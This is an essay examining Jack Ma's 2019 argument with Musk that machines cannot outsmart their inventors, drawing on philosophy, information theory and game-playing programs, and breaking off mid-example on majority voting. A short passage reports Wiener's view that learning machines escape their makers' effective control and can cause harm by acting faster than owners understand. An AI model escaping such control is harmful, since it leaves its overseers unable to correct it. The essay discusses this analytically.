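# Jack Ma's argument that AI cannot surpass the humans who invented it

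## What Ma and Musk said in Shanghai

Jack Ma, co-founder of the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba, argued in August 2019 that computers will never be smarter than humans, because humans invented them. He was speaking with Elon Musk, chief executive of the electric-car maker Tesla, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Musk expects artificial intelligence (AI) to far surpass human intelligence. Ma's reasoning, the maker argument for short, conflates three claims that could be true or false separately: makers are smarter than what they make, humans keep a kind of intelligence that machines lack, and makers keep control of what they make.

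The two men met on Thursday 29 August, during the opening ceremony of the second such conference (He and He, 2019, *Jack Ma and Elon Musk talk AI in Shanghai*). Ma was 54 and a month from stepping down as head of Alibaba. Musk was 48, and besides Tesla he had the rocket company SpaceX and Neuralink, which was developing implants to connect brains with computers. The conference drew executives from nearly 300 companies, according to Dai's *AI face-off*, and the session included prepared questions from Chinese internet users. No host steered the talk. Ma chose most of the topics and changed them often, so the argument about AI came in two parts, with Mars, jobs and education in between.

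Boreham and Ding's Shanghai Daily article, *Musk, Ma differ on status of computers vs humans*, includes a full transcript, which is rough in places. Musk appears to call humanity "bred out", probably a mishearing, since Bloomberg's reporters understood him to be calling people dumb. Caixin's *When Elon Met Jack* (2019) republishes Bloomberg's lightly edited quotations from the main exchanges. Their wording closely matches the transcript, but they appear in a different order.

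### The order of the remarks

Musk spoke first and said that people think of AI as "a smart human", but it will be "much smarter than the smartest human", and people will understand it about as well as chimpanzees understand people. He said human speech would be so slow for a computer that listening would be "like talking to a tree". His solution was for people to join with the machines through Neuralink.

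Ma replied that he was "not a tech guy", that 99.99% of predictions about the future had been wrong ("Including that one?" Musk asked), and that he did not think AI was a threat. He said those who worried about it had "college smartness", while "people like us, street smart" were never scared. Musk answered this remark with "it's like famous last words", before anyone had mentioned that humans invented the computer.

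Musk then talked about how quickly video games had progressed and suggested that humanity might be a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence (a bootloader is the small piece of code a computer needs to start). Ma proposed talking about something fun, and they turned to Mars. They moved on to jobs and then to education, where Ma made his remarks about mosquitoes and hearts.

Ma made the invention argument at the end of the discussion of education. He said he had never believed machines would control human beings. He argued that this was impossible because humans invented machines and cannot create anything smarter than themselves. Musk answered, "I very much disagree with that." Ma asked him for an example of an animal or thing made by people that was smarter than people, and Musk named computers. Ma then said that computers may be clever "but human beings are much smarter", and Musk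 said, "Yeah, definitely not."

The line that newspapers quoted most came only after that. Ma said that "we invented the computer" and that he had never seen a computer invent a human being. Musk did not reply to this directly. Ma had gone straight on to say that playing Go against a computer is as foolish as racing a car on foot, and when Musk spoke again, he asked Ma to name something humans do better.

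Short news reports could easily give readers a different impression of what Musk was answering. AFP's text, which ran in The News International's *Jack Ma vs Elon Musk* and in The Express Tribune, has the invention quotation first, then Ma's "I don't think it's a threat", then Musk's retort, "famous last words". AFP attached the retort to the right sentence, but readers will naturally take Musk to be answering the invention line just above it as well. Inc42's *Elon Musk Vs Jack Ma On Power Of AI* has the same sequence with the mosquito added in front. In the version that Caixin carried, the whole "famous last words" exchange follows the invention argument. Pandaily's *Elon Musk and Jack Ma Debate AI at World AI Conference* wrongly gives "definitely not" as Musk's reply to the remark that no computer has invented a human. Among the brief accounts, ITPro's *Ma and Musk trade clashing view in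 AI threat* kept the "street smart" remark and Musk's quip together.

Musk rejected the invention argument outright and gave reasons. His other retort, "Famous last words", was a warning against complacency and did not address whether a product can outdo its maker. The order of the exchange matters because, if that had been his reply to the invention argument, he would have answered it only with a joke.

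### The maker argument

Ma started from his conclusion about control and then gave the grounds for it. Put in logical order, the argument runs:

1. Human beings invented machines.
2. "According to the science", human beings can never create an animal smarter than themselves.
3. So machines cannot be smarter than human beings.
4. So machines cannot control human beings.

Ma did not say which science he had in mind. Boreham and Ding give the word in his rule as "animal", but it is fair to read the rule more broadly, because Caixin has "another thing" and Ma's own follow-up question covered "animals or things". If the rule applied only to animals, it would leave out computers and the argument would fail at once. The rule rests on a still more general claim, the maker premise, that nothing can make something smarter than itself. The rest of the argument depends on this premise, and Ma's assertion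 alone does not settle whether it is true.

The last step, from "machines cannot be smarter" to "machines cannot control us", also assumes that only something smarter than people could control them. Ma did not state this assumption, and Musk did not address it.

Ma supported his main argument with several other remarks. He said that no computer has ever invented a human being. He also said that man "can never make another man" and "cannot even make a mosquito", so people should have confidence in themselves. Computers have chips and people have hearts, he said, and wisdom comes from the heart. He called a computer "just a toy". Some of these remarks are about what people can build and others are about what people are, and Ma moved between the two without noting the difference.

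Ma defined "clever" as academic and "knowledge-driven", and smart as "experience-driven". He called computers clever and human beings smart. This closely resembles his earlier contrast between college-smart people who fear AI and street-smart people who do not, except that computers now take the place of the college-smart. Later in the talk he made a different distinction, saying that machines will always do better at things with order and logic, and people at things without them. His example was love, which he said normally has no reason.

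The definitions allow Ma to make some large concessions. While discussing education, he said he was sure that machines would be "much more clever than human beings" in the future, and he granted that they already remember better and calculate faster. When Musk pressed him near the end, Ma added that the computer was only one clever tool and that people would make others much cleverer than computers.

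These concessions weaken the argument more than Ma seems to have noticed. If people can make a machine cleverer than themselves, then by Ma's own account the maker premise is false for cleverness. It can hold only for smartness, the kind of ability that comes from experience. But humans invented the clever machine too, so the fact that they invented AI can't be what keeps them smarter than it. Ma would need a separate reason why smartness cannot pass from maker to machine, and the closest he came to giving one was his contrast between chips and hearts.

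### Musk's replies

Musk replied that humans are "not the last step in evolution". People were once primitive, he said, things have become far smarter since, and the process will continue. He noted that programs had beaten the champions at chess and Go. He complained that "we just keep moving the goal posts", meaning that people treat a skill as a mark of intelligence until a computer acquires it. He said that the range of intellectual work in which humans still lead shrinks every year, and that people will soon be "far, far surpassed in every single way" unless civilization ends first. He challenged Ma to name something humans do better, so that they could see whether computers would catch up.

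Ma did not name anything at that point and replied with the remark about cleverer tools to come. His comments about love and disorder some minutes later are the closest thing to an answer in the transcript.

Musk's case also has a gap, because a program can be superhuman at one task without being superhuman at most tasks. The chess and Go programs were superhuman in the narrow sense that they played those games better than the best humans. A system that was superhuman across most tasks would outdo the best humans at nearly everything people use their minds for. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, had made this point while sharing a stage with Ma in Beijing in 2016. He said that being able to play Go doesn't help a computer solve "other problems in other places", whereas people have common sense and can apply what they learn in one field to another. Three months after the Shanghai talk,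 the former diplomat Fu Ying drew a similar distinction in a speech that Fu (2020) published as *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言*. She said that AI had already overtaken humans in some specific fields and under certain constraints, and that the range of those fields was growing quickly, but that super-AI was still a long way off.

Musk drew a broad conclusion in Shanghai from narrow examples. He tried to connect them by saying that AI advances by solving problems with more and more "degrees of freedom", roughly the number of ways in which a situation can vary. Checkers has few, he said, chess has many more, Go has orders of magnitude more again, and reality has the most of all. Most of the evidence he offered in 2019 came from board games, and someone who accepted all of those results could still have doubted that the trend would extend to reality.

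### Earlier versions of the argument

Ma had been making a similar argument for more than three years. At the 2016 forum with Zuckerberg, just after Google's program AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go, he said that machines would become "stronger and smarter" than people but would never be wiser. *Tech titans talk of men and machines* (Ma Si, 2016) contains edited excerpts from that talk, and China Daily's *Jack Ma and Mark Zuckerberg share thoughts on innovation, culture and philosophy* (2016) has a fuller quotation, in which he says that only humans have "wisdom, soul and heart".

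At a technology exposition in Wuxi in September 2017, Ma said, "Humans have wisdom, animals have instinct and machines have intelligence." Fishwick (2017), in *Jack Ma*, also reports that he compared competing with a machine to racing a train, clearly an earlier version of the car comparison he made in Shanghai.

A month later, Ma came closer to the maker argument in a keynote at an Alibaba conference in Hangzhou. The Star's *Jack Ma* (2017) and the South China Morning Post's *The simple reason technology will never replace humans, according to Jack Ma* both covered the speech; Alibaba owns the second newspaper. Ma said that AlphaGo should play AlphaGo 2.0 and not people, and that there was no need to be upset at losing to it, because the loss shows that "we're smart, because we created it". He was giving people credit for the success of a machine that had just won, and his reasoning put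 no limit on how good the machine could get. In Shanghai, he drew a much stronger conclusion from the fact that people invented the technology.

In an interview at Davos in January 2018, excerpted in the World Economic Forum's *Jack Ma on the IQ of love*, Ma said that the computer "will always be smarter than you are" but never as wise. He also called AI and big data "a threat to human beings" at Davos, which is hard to reconcile with what he told Musk the next year. In Seoul, also in 2018, he told students at Yonsei University that a computer will win any contest of knowledge but has no chance in a contest of wisdom, according to *Jack Ma*, a page on Alibaba's news site, Alizila.

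The sharpest contrast with this argument is Ma's own speech at the first Shanghai conference, in September 2018. He said that machines would outsmart humans (Xu, 2018, *Does Your Factory Have AI?*) and that people should learn to revere machine intelligence. In remarks collected in *Business leaders have their say on AI* (Zhang, 2018), he called the term "artificial" intelligence somewhat arrogant and said "machine intelligence" would be better. He explained why in the Chinese text of the speech, in *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享*, saying that a car runs faster than a person without imitating legs, and that a computer likewise has to think in its own way and not as a brain does.

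Within a year, at the same conference, Ma went from saying that machines would outsmart people to saying that people could never make anything smarter than themselves. He had probably not changed his mind, since he was drawing the same distinction in different words. Until 2018 he called machines "smart" and humans "wise", and in 2019 he called machines "clever" and humans "smart". Alizila's *Jack Ma Calls for Wisdom and Innovation at World AI Conference* records him pairing machine intelligence with human wisdom again in 2020. The claim that people cannot create something smarter than themselves does seem new in 2019. None of these reports from 2016 to 2018 has Ma making it, and several have him expecting people to create such a thing.

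### How people took it

Many viewers thought Ma did better than Musk, or at least that Musk did badly. Bloomberg's *The Time a Jet-Lagged Musk Made Alibaba's Jack Ma Sound Grounded* described Ma as the more polished and down-to-earth speaker, who "came across as more reasonable than the erratic Musk". The reporters mostly criticized Musk's delivery, noting that he had flown in late across the Pacific and kept trailing off into tangents. They did not examine whether machines can surpass their makers. The Next Web's *Elon Musk seemed unhinged 'debating' AI with Jack Ma* (2019) was harsher on Musk and called the event a "strange, awkward, passive-aggressive bicker".

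Others were disappointed in both. In *Elon Musk and Jack Ma offer the same old, same old* (2019), a Reuters report carried by BusinessLIVE, a technology worker in the audience said the two "were each talking about their own separate topics". Another audience member said that Musk had repeated himself and that Ma "was just being Jack Ma". Pandaily similarly described the event as alternating monologues with little interaction.

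According to CGTN (2019), the Chinese press had billed the meeting as a clash of "the two Mas" because Musk's name in Chinese begins with the same syllable. CGTN summarized Ma's argument as the claim that computers can never surpass human intelligence because they are machines created by humans. Internet users were divided. Among the comments gathered in ifeng's *马云和马斯克就这么“吵”起来了 中外网友们站谁呢?*, one called Ma's view the better and smarter of the two, and another said that Musk was to Ma as AI is to humans. Several instead criticized Ma's prediction that AI would let people work three days a week, four hours a day. Ma had praised the "996" schedule, nine to nine, six days a week, earlier that year, and one user asked what people were supposed to live on for the rest of the time.

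## Does a maker have to be smarter than what it makes?

The closest philosophical precursor to the maker premise, that nothing can make something smarter than itself, is in Descartes's *Meditation III* (1641). Descartes held that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect, so "the more perfect" cannot come from "the less perfect". He used this to argue that God exists, reasoning that he was not perfect himself, so only a perfect being could have caused his idea of one.

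The principle would not help Ma much even if it were true. It covers the "efficient and total cause" of a thing, and an engineer is only part of the total cause of a computer program. The rest includes other people's mathematics, the data, and the machine that runs the program. Perhaps all these causes together must contain as much "reality" as the program, but the program could still outdo the engineer.

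Critics at the time, chiefly the friar Marin Mersenne, objected that sun, rain and earth have no life and yet produce flies, as people then believed. Descartes responds in *Objections I and II, and Replies* that animals have no reason, so lifeless matter already has whatever perfection they have. If flies do have something more, he adds, then sun, rain and earth are not their whole cause. That second answer means no example could refute the principle, because he could always say that his critics had overlooked part of the cause.

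Ada Lovelace made the best-known version of the point about computers in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" (the website Classics in the History of Psychology reproduces the notes). But she also expected it to settle questions that human brains could not "work out unerringly". Her example was a set of about 295 numbers describing irregularities in the moon's motion. Astronomers had calculated them separately, and their results fully agreed for only 101. She thought the engine would eliminate the calculation errors that usually caused such disagreements. So although Lovelace denied that the machine could have ideas of its own, she did not think its makers' abilities limited how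 well it could perform.

### Turing's pupil and teacher

The mathematician Alan Turing answered the objection that any intelligence in a machine merely reflects that of its creator in "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He compared this view to giving a teacher the credit for a pupil's discoveries. The teacher might be pleased with his methods, but he would not claim the results unless he had told them to the pupil. He would also foresee only in broad outline what the pupil might do.

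Comparing a programmer to a teacher works well against the idea that a machine's achievements really belong to its programmer. It is weaker against the premise that a maker has to be smarter than what it makes. A pupil arrives with a brain that the teacher did not make, while a defender of Ma could say that a programmer has to supply everything.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had described only the machines she knew about, and had not shown that every possible machine would be like them. He also rejected the claim that a machine can never surprise us. Machines often surprised him, he wrote, usually because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect. He thought the claim rested on the false assumption that a mind that learns a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. If that were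 so, anyone who knew the axioms of geometry would know all the theorems. A programmer can understand every line of a program and still not know what it will produce, so a machine that only follows instructions can arrive at something its maker did not know.

### Ashby on selection

By then the idea of a machine beating its designer had reached the magazines. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) granted that a chess machine might well defeat the person who designed its program, and added that an annoyed designer could easily weaken its play. (The designer in this example has lost the lead in skill but kept control.)

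W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, took up this question in a 1952 talk, "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?" He set aside wins due only to faster calculation and asked whether a machine could develop a better strategy than its designer could give it. He concluded that it could, as long as the designer built in a source of random variation and a test instead of trying to supply the strategy. The machine then keeps whatever passes the test. This process is selection, and neither the random source nor the test needs any intelligence.

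Suppose that one random design in 1,000 is better than the best the designer can do, and that a test can identify such designs. Each trial then has a 0.999 probability of failing, so the chance that 3,000 independent trials all fail is 0.999 to the power 3,000, or about 5%. The designer therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one better design, without having to understand why it is better. With 1,000 trials, the chance is about 63%.

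Whether a maker can build something smarter than itself depends on whether it can test the result. In chess, a beginner who knows the rules can see who won, even if neither player's moves made any sense to him. One game is not enough, because a new design that is only as good as the designer's own would still win about half of its decisive games. The designer would have to run long matches to screen out designs that won by luck, which would take more computing but no more insight.

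One in 1,000 is also a generous figure. Suppose a better player needs ten separate improvements, each found once in 1,000 tries. The chance of getting all ten at once is one in 10^30. If the test can detect each improvement separately and the machine keeps it, finding all ten takes about 10,000 tries on average. Selection works well only when progress can be made in small steps and each step can be measured.

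Ma's defenders could ask what the test for wisdom would be, which seems to be their best reply. People can often check an answer they could not have found, such as a proof, a forecast or a bridge design, but it is much less clear how they would recognise advice wiser than their own. Still, this would only show that selection needs a usable test, not that the maker has to be smarter than the product.

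### Von Neumann's threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann studied machines that build other machines. His *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which Arthur Burks completed and published in 1966, after von Neumann's death, starts from an intuition much like Ma's. A machine should be more complicated than any machine it builds, because it seems to need both a full description of the product and the equipment to follow that description. Complexity would then fall with each generation. Living things, however, reproduce without getting simpler, and some lineages have become far more complex.

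Von Neumann solved this by separating the builder from its instructions. His machine has a part that builds whatever a tape describes, a part that copies the tape, and a part that controls the other two. If the tape describes these three parts, the machine builds a copy of itself and gives the copy its own tape. If the tape also describes some extra device, the machine builds a descendant that has the device, even though the machine itself never had it, and the descendant can pass it on. A random change to the tape can have the same effect. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a threshold of complexity can make only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can make more complex ones.

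The description of the extra device must still come from a designer who edits the tape or from chance followed by selection. Complexity is also not the same as intelligence, and von Neumann admitted that his notion of complexity was vague. But the argument removes the main reason for thinking that a product must be simpler than its maker.

### Evolution and the mosquito

Evolution is the main historical counterexample to the premise that a maker must be smarter than what it makes. Random variation and natural selection have no intelligence, yet they produced human beings. When Musk brought up evolution in Shanghai, he was talking about what might come after people and did not make this argument.

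Ma could answer that evolution is not a maker, because it has no plan, and limit the premise to makers with minds. He would then have to explain why a mind cannot do what a mindless process did, even by copying it. Turing suggested copying evolution later in his 1950 paper. He compared changes to a learning machine with mutations, and the experimenter's judgment with natural selection, and he hoped that an intelligent experimenter would be faster than evolution. Someone who believes that God designed human beings can reject the counterexample, but then the premise rests on theology and not on the science Ma appealed to.

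Evolution shows that a process can produce something more intelligent than itself. But it took billions of years and an enormous number of organisms, so it doesn't show that engineers can do the same with the time and resources they have.

Ma said that man "cannot even make a mosquito" to show how little people can create, but the example undermines his argument. A mosquito is far less intelligent than a person, yet people are still far from being able to make one. Synthetic biologists have built bacterial genomes and yeast chromosomes from scratch, but they run them inside existing cells. Being more intelligent than something is therefore not enough to make it. A pocket calculator is easy to make and is better at arithmetic than anyone, so how hard something is to make is a poor guide to how intelligent it is.

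The remark would support Ma only if people had to build an animal before they could build an intelligent machine. He had rejected that idea himself in 2018, when he compared cars and legs.

### The information argument

Information theory offers a more rigorous version of the premise. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data, written K, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million digits of pi have a low K, because a short program can generate them, while a million coin flips almost certainly have a K of about a million bits. For any program f and input x,

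K(f(x)) ≤ K(f) + K(x) + c,

where c is a fixed constant. In words, the output of a program cannot contain much more information than the program and its input. If programmers write the program and choose the input, then it may look as though nothing can come out that they did not put in.

The inequality is correct, but it does not limit skill. The rules of chess fit on a page or two, yet they determine the best result each side can force from every position, because the usual drawing rules make the game finite. A short program could find a perfect move by following every possible line of play to the end and working backwards. By this measure, a perfect chess player contains very little information, less than many bad players with long lists of memorised openings. But the short program would never finish, because there are about 10^120 possible games, as Claude Shannon, the founder of information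 theory, estimated in 1950. Players therefore lack computation, which a machine can supply without anyone adding information.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) treat this more formally in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Their leading example is AlphaZero. Its learning method and game rules are simple to describe, but it ends up with megabytes of learned numbers that let it play better than any human. Classical information theory seems to imply that it learned almost nothing. They trace the problem to an assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. For such an observer, a description of AlphaZero is as good as the finished player, but everyone else needs thousands of hours of computing to get from one to the other.

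They therefore propose a measure for observers with limited computing. Among all programs that can predict some data within a fixed time, they choose the one with the smallest total when its own length is added to the length of whatever it fails to predict. They call this program's length the "epiplexity" of the data, the amount of structure that such an observer can extract. Whatever the program fails to predict looks random to the observer.

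Computing can increase epiplexity, as one of their experiments showed. They took a row of 64 cells, each on or off, and updated it 48 times, using rules that set each cell's next state based only on that cell and its two neighbours. Then they trained language models to predict the last row from the first. One rule produced patterns that the models learned almost immediately, and another produced results they could not predict at all. A third, just as short as the others, produced data in which the models found more structure the longer they trained.

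Finzi and colleagues also discuss a modern belief related to the maker premise, that a model trained on human writing can at best match the people who wrote it. They quote an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. The author of a murder mystery can pick the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a model that predicts the name before the book reveals it has to work from the clues to the culprit, which the author never had to do. To test the idea, the researchers generated sequences from a table that gives, for each of eight symbols, the probability of each symbol coming next, and hid part of the table from the model. The model learned to estimate the missing entries from the sequence itself, which the program that generated the data does not do.

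These are small artificial tasks, and epiplexity measures how much structure a model picks up, not how useful that structure is. The researchers can also prove much less than they measure. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, they show that the epiplexity of some kinds of data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size. That still seems enough to show that the information argument doesn't hold in general, since a learner can acquire methods that its source never used.

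The input term in the inequality weakens the argument further, because input can come from sources other than the maker's mind, such as measurements of the world, the writings of millions of strangers, or the random numbers in Ashby's machine.

### Landgrebe and Smith's case against human-level AI

A person can reject the maker premise and still think that human-level AI is impossible. Probably the most developed case for this is the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), by Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Their argument is mathematical. They say that computers can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can obtain adequate models of human beings and their surroundings, because these are complex systems that keep changing their parts, boundaries and behaviour. They conclude that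 no computer can reproduce what such systems do.

The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) give the example of a non-ergodic gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, but nearly every individual player loses about 5% a round in the long run. They say that human life is also non-ergodic, so the data a program meets in use will always differ from its training data, and good results in training don't guarantee good results in use.

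They do not claim that the mind is more than physical. They answer the objection that a computer could in principle simulate a brain by saying that someone would first have to specify the state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles and their surroundings.

None of these steps involves how smart the maker is. Landgrebe and Smith come closest to Ma in a closing remark that they do not think the human mind can create mathematics that captures complex systems as a whole. But that limit applies to all organisms and, in their view, to the rest of nature, so it would rule out a faithful computer model of a mosquito as well as one of a person. It also limits only what computers can do, and would not stop people from growing a superior brain out of living cells, which the maker premise forbids. When the first edition appeared, Smith said in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher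 claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) that overcoming the barriers would need a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus, adding, "We are not holding our breath."

Simon (2023), a philosopher at the Université de Montréal who reviewed the first edition, doubts that people handle complex systems as well as the argument requires. People do not predict hurricanes accurately either, and their best tools for dealing with them are imperfect computer models. If rough models are good enough for people, they may be good enough for machines. Simon also distinguishes copying a particular system from making another of the same kind. A computer can simulate a realistic hurricane even though nobody can say to the minute when a given hurricane will reach land. Similarly, human-level AI would only need to be intelligent, not to duplicate anyone's brain.

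The lack of a guarantee also doesn't make failure certain. Evolution produced the brain without a model of it or any guarantee of success, and selection and training likewise let engineers find programs that nobody could have specified in advance. Landgrebe and Smith count trained language models as huge, implicit models too, and expect them to fail on anything absent from their training data.

That prediction can be tested, and a similar one they made has fared poorly. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that human dialogue could not be modelled mathematically, so no program could emulate it. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject. In 2026 they attributed much of the models' success on standard tests to leaked answers, but granted that flawed tests do not prove the models lack the ability. Leaked answers cannot explain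 a correct proof of a previously unproved theorem, or a win over the world's best player with moves that no one had played before.

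## Programs that outplayed the people who made them

Ma's claim that AI cannot surpass its inventors is easiest to test on games, because a person and a program can play each other and the rules determine who won. Programs have been outplaying their makers since the 1950s.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned to play checkers. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that with only eight to ten hours of play, a computer could learn to play a better game than the person who programmed it.

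The program looked at least three moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. It then chose its move on the assumption that the opponent would always make the reply that was worst for it. The score was a weighted sum of features of the board:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f compared the two sides on one feature, such as how freely their pieces could move, and each w set how much that feature counted. Samuel listed 38 features, and the program used 16 of them at a time. He did not specify how much each one mattered, or even whether having it was good or bad. He fixed only the value of being ahead in pieces, which he scored separately, because the program needed some indication of its goal.

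The program learned the weights by checking its scores against its own look-ahead. Suppose the sum put a position at +4, but a search several moves deeper gave +10. The first figure was probably too low, since the deeper search usually gives a more reliable score by evaluating positions nearer the end of the game. The program then gave more weight to features that had counted in its favour and less to those that had counted against it. It made these changes gradually, using a running record of how well each feature had predicted such errors. It moved a feature that kept predicting badly to the bottom of the reserve list and tried another.

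Much of this learning happened through self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost three times, the program changed Alpha's weights drastically, because Alpha was probably stuck.

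Over a first series of 28 games, play improved from "extremely poor" to about the level of a better-than-average player. Progress was erratic, and Alpha lost five of the last seven games. Samuel then made the learning more cautious. In the first 28 games of a second series, Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six.

Most of the improvement must have come from the weights, which Samuel had not supplied and did not know. The program ran on the same computer throughout, so faster calculation cannot explain the gain. Samuel did supply the features, and he wrote that nobody had yet found a satisfactory way for the program to invent its own.

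The program was never superhuman at checkers, though people often said it was. It won a publicized game in 1962 against Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reproduces an account by Jonathan Schaeffer, who later led the team behind Chinook, a stronger checkers program. Schaeffer found that Nealey lost through an elementary blunder and then failed to exploit a serious mistake by the program. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world title and lost all eight.

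A program that beats its own maker refutes the maker premise, at least for that task, even if many champions can still beat the program. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, the British AI researcher Michie (1973) judged that Samuel's program had become as strong as a good county player and much stronger than Samuel. He added that this had helped to discredit the cruder versions of the doctrine that "you only get out what you put in".

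### Samuel's dispute with Wiener

Samuel himself went on defending a version of that doctrine against Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and used the checkers program as his main example. He wrote that people who had played it said it showed originality, both in its tactics and in how it weighted its strategy. He concluded that such machines had escaped "from the completely effective control" of the man who made them.

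Samuel replied in the same journal, *Science*, that September. In the extracts quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine has no will and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. In his view, anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

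Samuel's reply is probably the closest an expert has come to Ma's view, even though Samuel's own program had outplayed him. The reply is compatible with his 1959 result because it was about will and intentions, while the result was about skill. Samuel had put in the goal himself, and he noted in 1959 that if he had reversed the sign of the term for being ahead in pieces, the program would have learned to get better and better at giving its pieces away. But the weights were not in the program when he wrote it. They were "put in" only in the sense that they followed from his rules and the games played, and Turing had already argued against the idea that people know everything that follows from their own rules. Samuel's reply therefore supports Ma's claim about control much more than his claim about intelligence.

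Wiener thought a machine could be dangerous even if it was no smarter than people, simply because it acts faster than they can understand what it is doing. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner could go bankrupt from a vast stock of unsold bottles before realising that he should have stopped it. If Wiener was right, Ma's last step, from "not smarter" to "not in control", fails even if machines cannot be smarter than the people who made them.

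In *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book about cybernetics and religion, Wiener asks whether a creator can play a serious game against his own creature, as God plays against the Devil in the Book of Job. He thought the contest could be real if the creator's power had limits, as an inventor's does, even though the creature seems to owe its maker every power it has. He cited Samuel's checkers program as evidence that such games already took place.

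Samuel did not change his mind. Commenting on an earlier Wiener paper in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later worries "almost paranoid" and largely unjustified. He also wrote that Wiener, who in 1952 thought some human tasks were beyond computers, had "erred in assuming that the difficult was, in fact, impossible", which is also a fair criticism of the maker argument.

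### From Deep Blue to AlphaGo Zero

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Musk told Ma that Kasparov had been "crushed", but the score was 3½ to 2½. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second and judged them largely by criteria that its engineers had worked out with grandmasters' help. The engineers could not have matched Kasparov themselves, but someone could still see the result as human chess knowledge combined with a computer's speed.

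Go has far more possible moves than chess, and good positions are hard to describe in rules, so speed alone was not enough. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first trained AlphaGo to predict the moves in a large collection of human games, then improved it by having it play against itself. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. In the second game, it played a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times.

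In October 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. The earlier AlphaGo had started from human games, so a defender of Ma could have argued that its skill came from people, but that objection didn't apply to AlphaGo Zero. Its makers gave it the rules, a learning method and a neural network. The network was a large set of adjustable numbers used to turn a board position into a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. These numbers were random at first, so the program began by playing randomly.

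The training repeated a short cycle. Before each move, the program used the network to guide a search through 1,600 simulated continuations. The search usually found better moves than the network alone because it examined the positions that moves led to. When the game ended, the program adjusted the network to bring its suggested moves closer to those the search had selected, and its estimate closer to the actual result. The improved network then made the next search stronger. Samuel had used the same basic idea when he corrected his program's initial evaluation of a position using the results of looking further ahead. The training is also a form of selection, as Ashby had proposed, with the rules of Go as the test.

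After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. DeepMind also trained a similar network to imitate strong human players. Imitation worked well at first, but the network ended up weaker at Go than AlphaGo Zero, even though it was better at predicting professional players' moves.

According to Boreham and Ding's transcript, Musk credited the 100–0 score to "Alpha Zero", a later program that applied a more general version of the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. AlphaZero did beat AlphaGo Zero, but only by about 60 games to 40. The mistake doesn't affect Musk's argument, since both programs learned without human games and were superhuman at Go.

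### Models trained only on weaker players

Language models first learn by imitating what people have written, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. Its success therefore doesn't show whether a program that only imitates people can become better than them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with chess.

The researchers took about a billion human games from the website Lichess and trained separate models on games between players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The models learned only to predict the next symbol in the written record of a game. The researchers did not give them the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. They tested each model's strength in 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, at three levels of difficulty. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

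The model capped at 1,000 reached a rating of about 1,450, and the model capped at 1,300 reached about 1,500. The first model's gain is large, since by the standard rating formula a player rated 450 points above an opponent should take about 93% of the available points.

The gain depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely choice. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move about as often as it predicts the players in its data would, including their blunders. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under idealised assumptions, a model used this way cannot beat the best of the people it learned from, because it performs at their average. At a temperature close to zero, it almost always plays the move it predicts is most common, which is in effect a vote among the players.

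The arithmetic of voting shows why this helps. Suppose three advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

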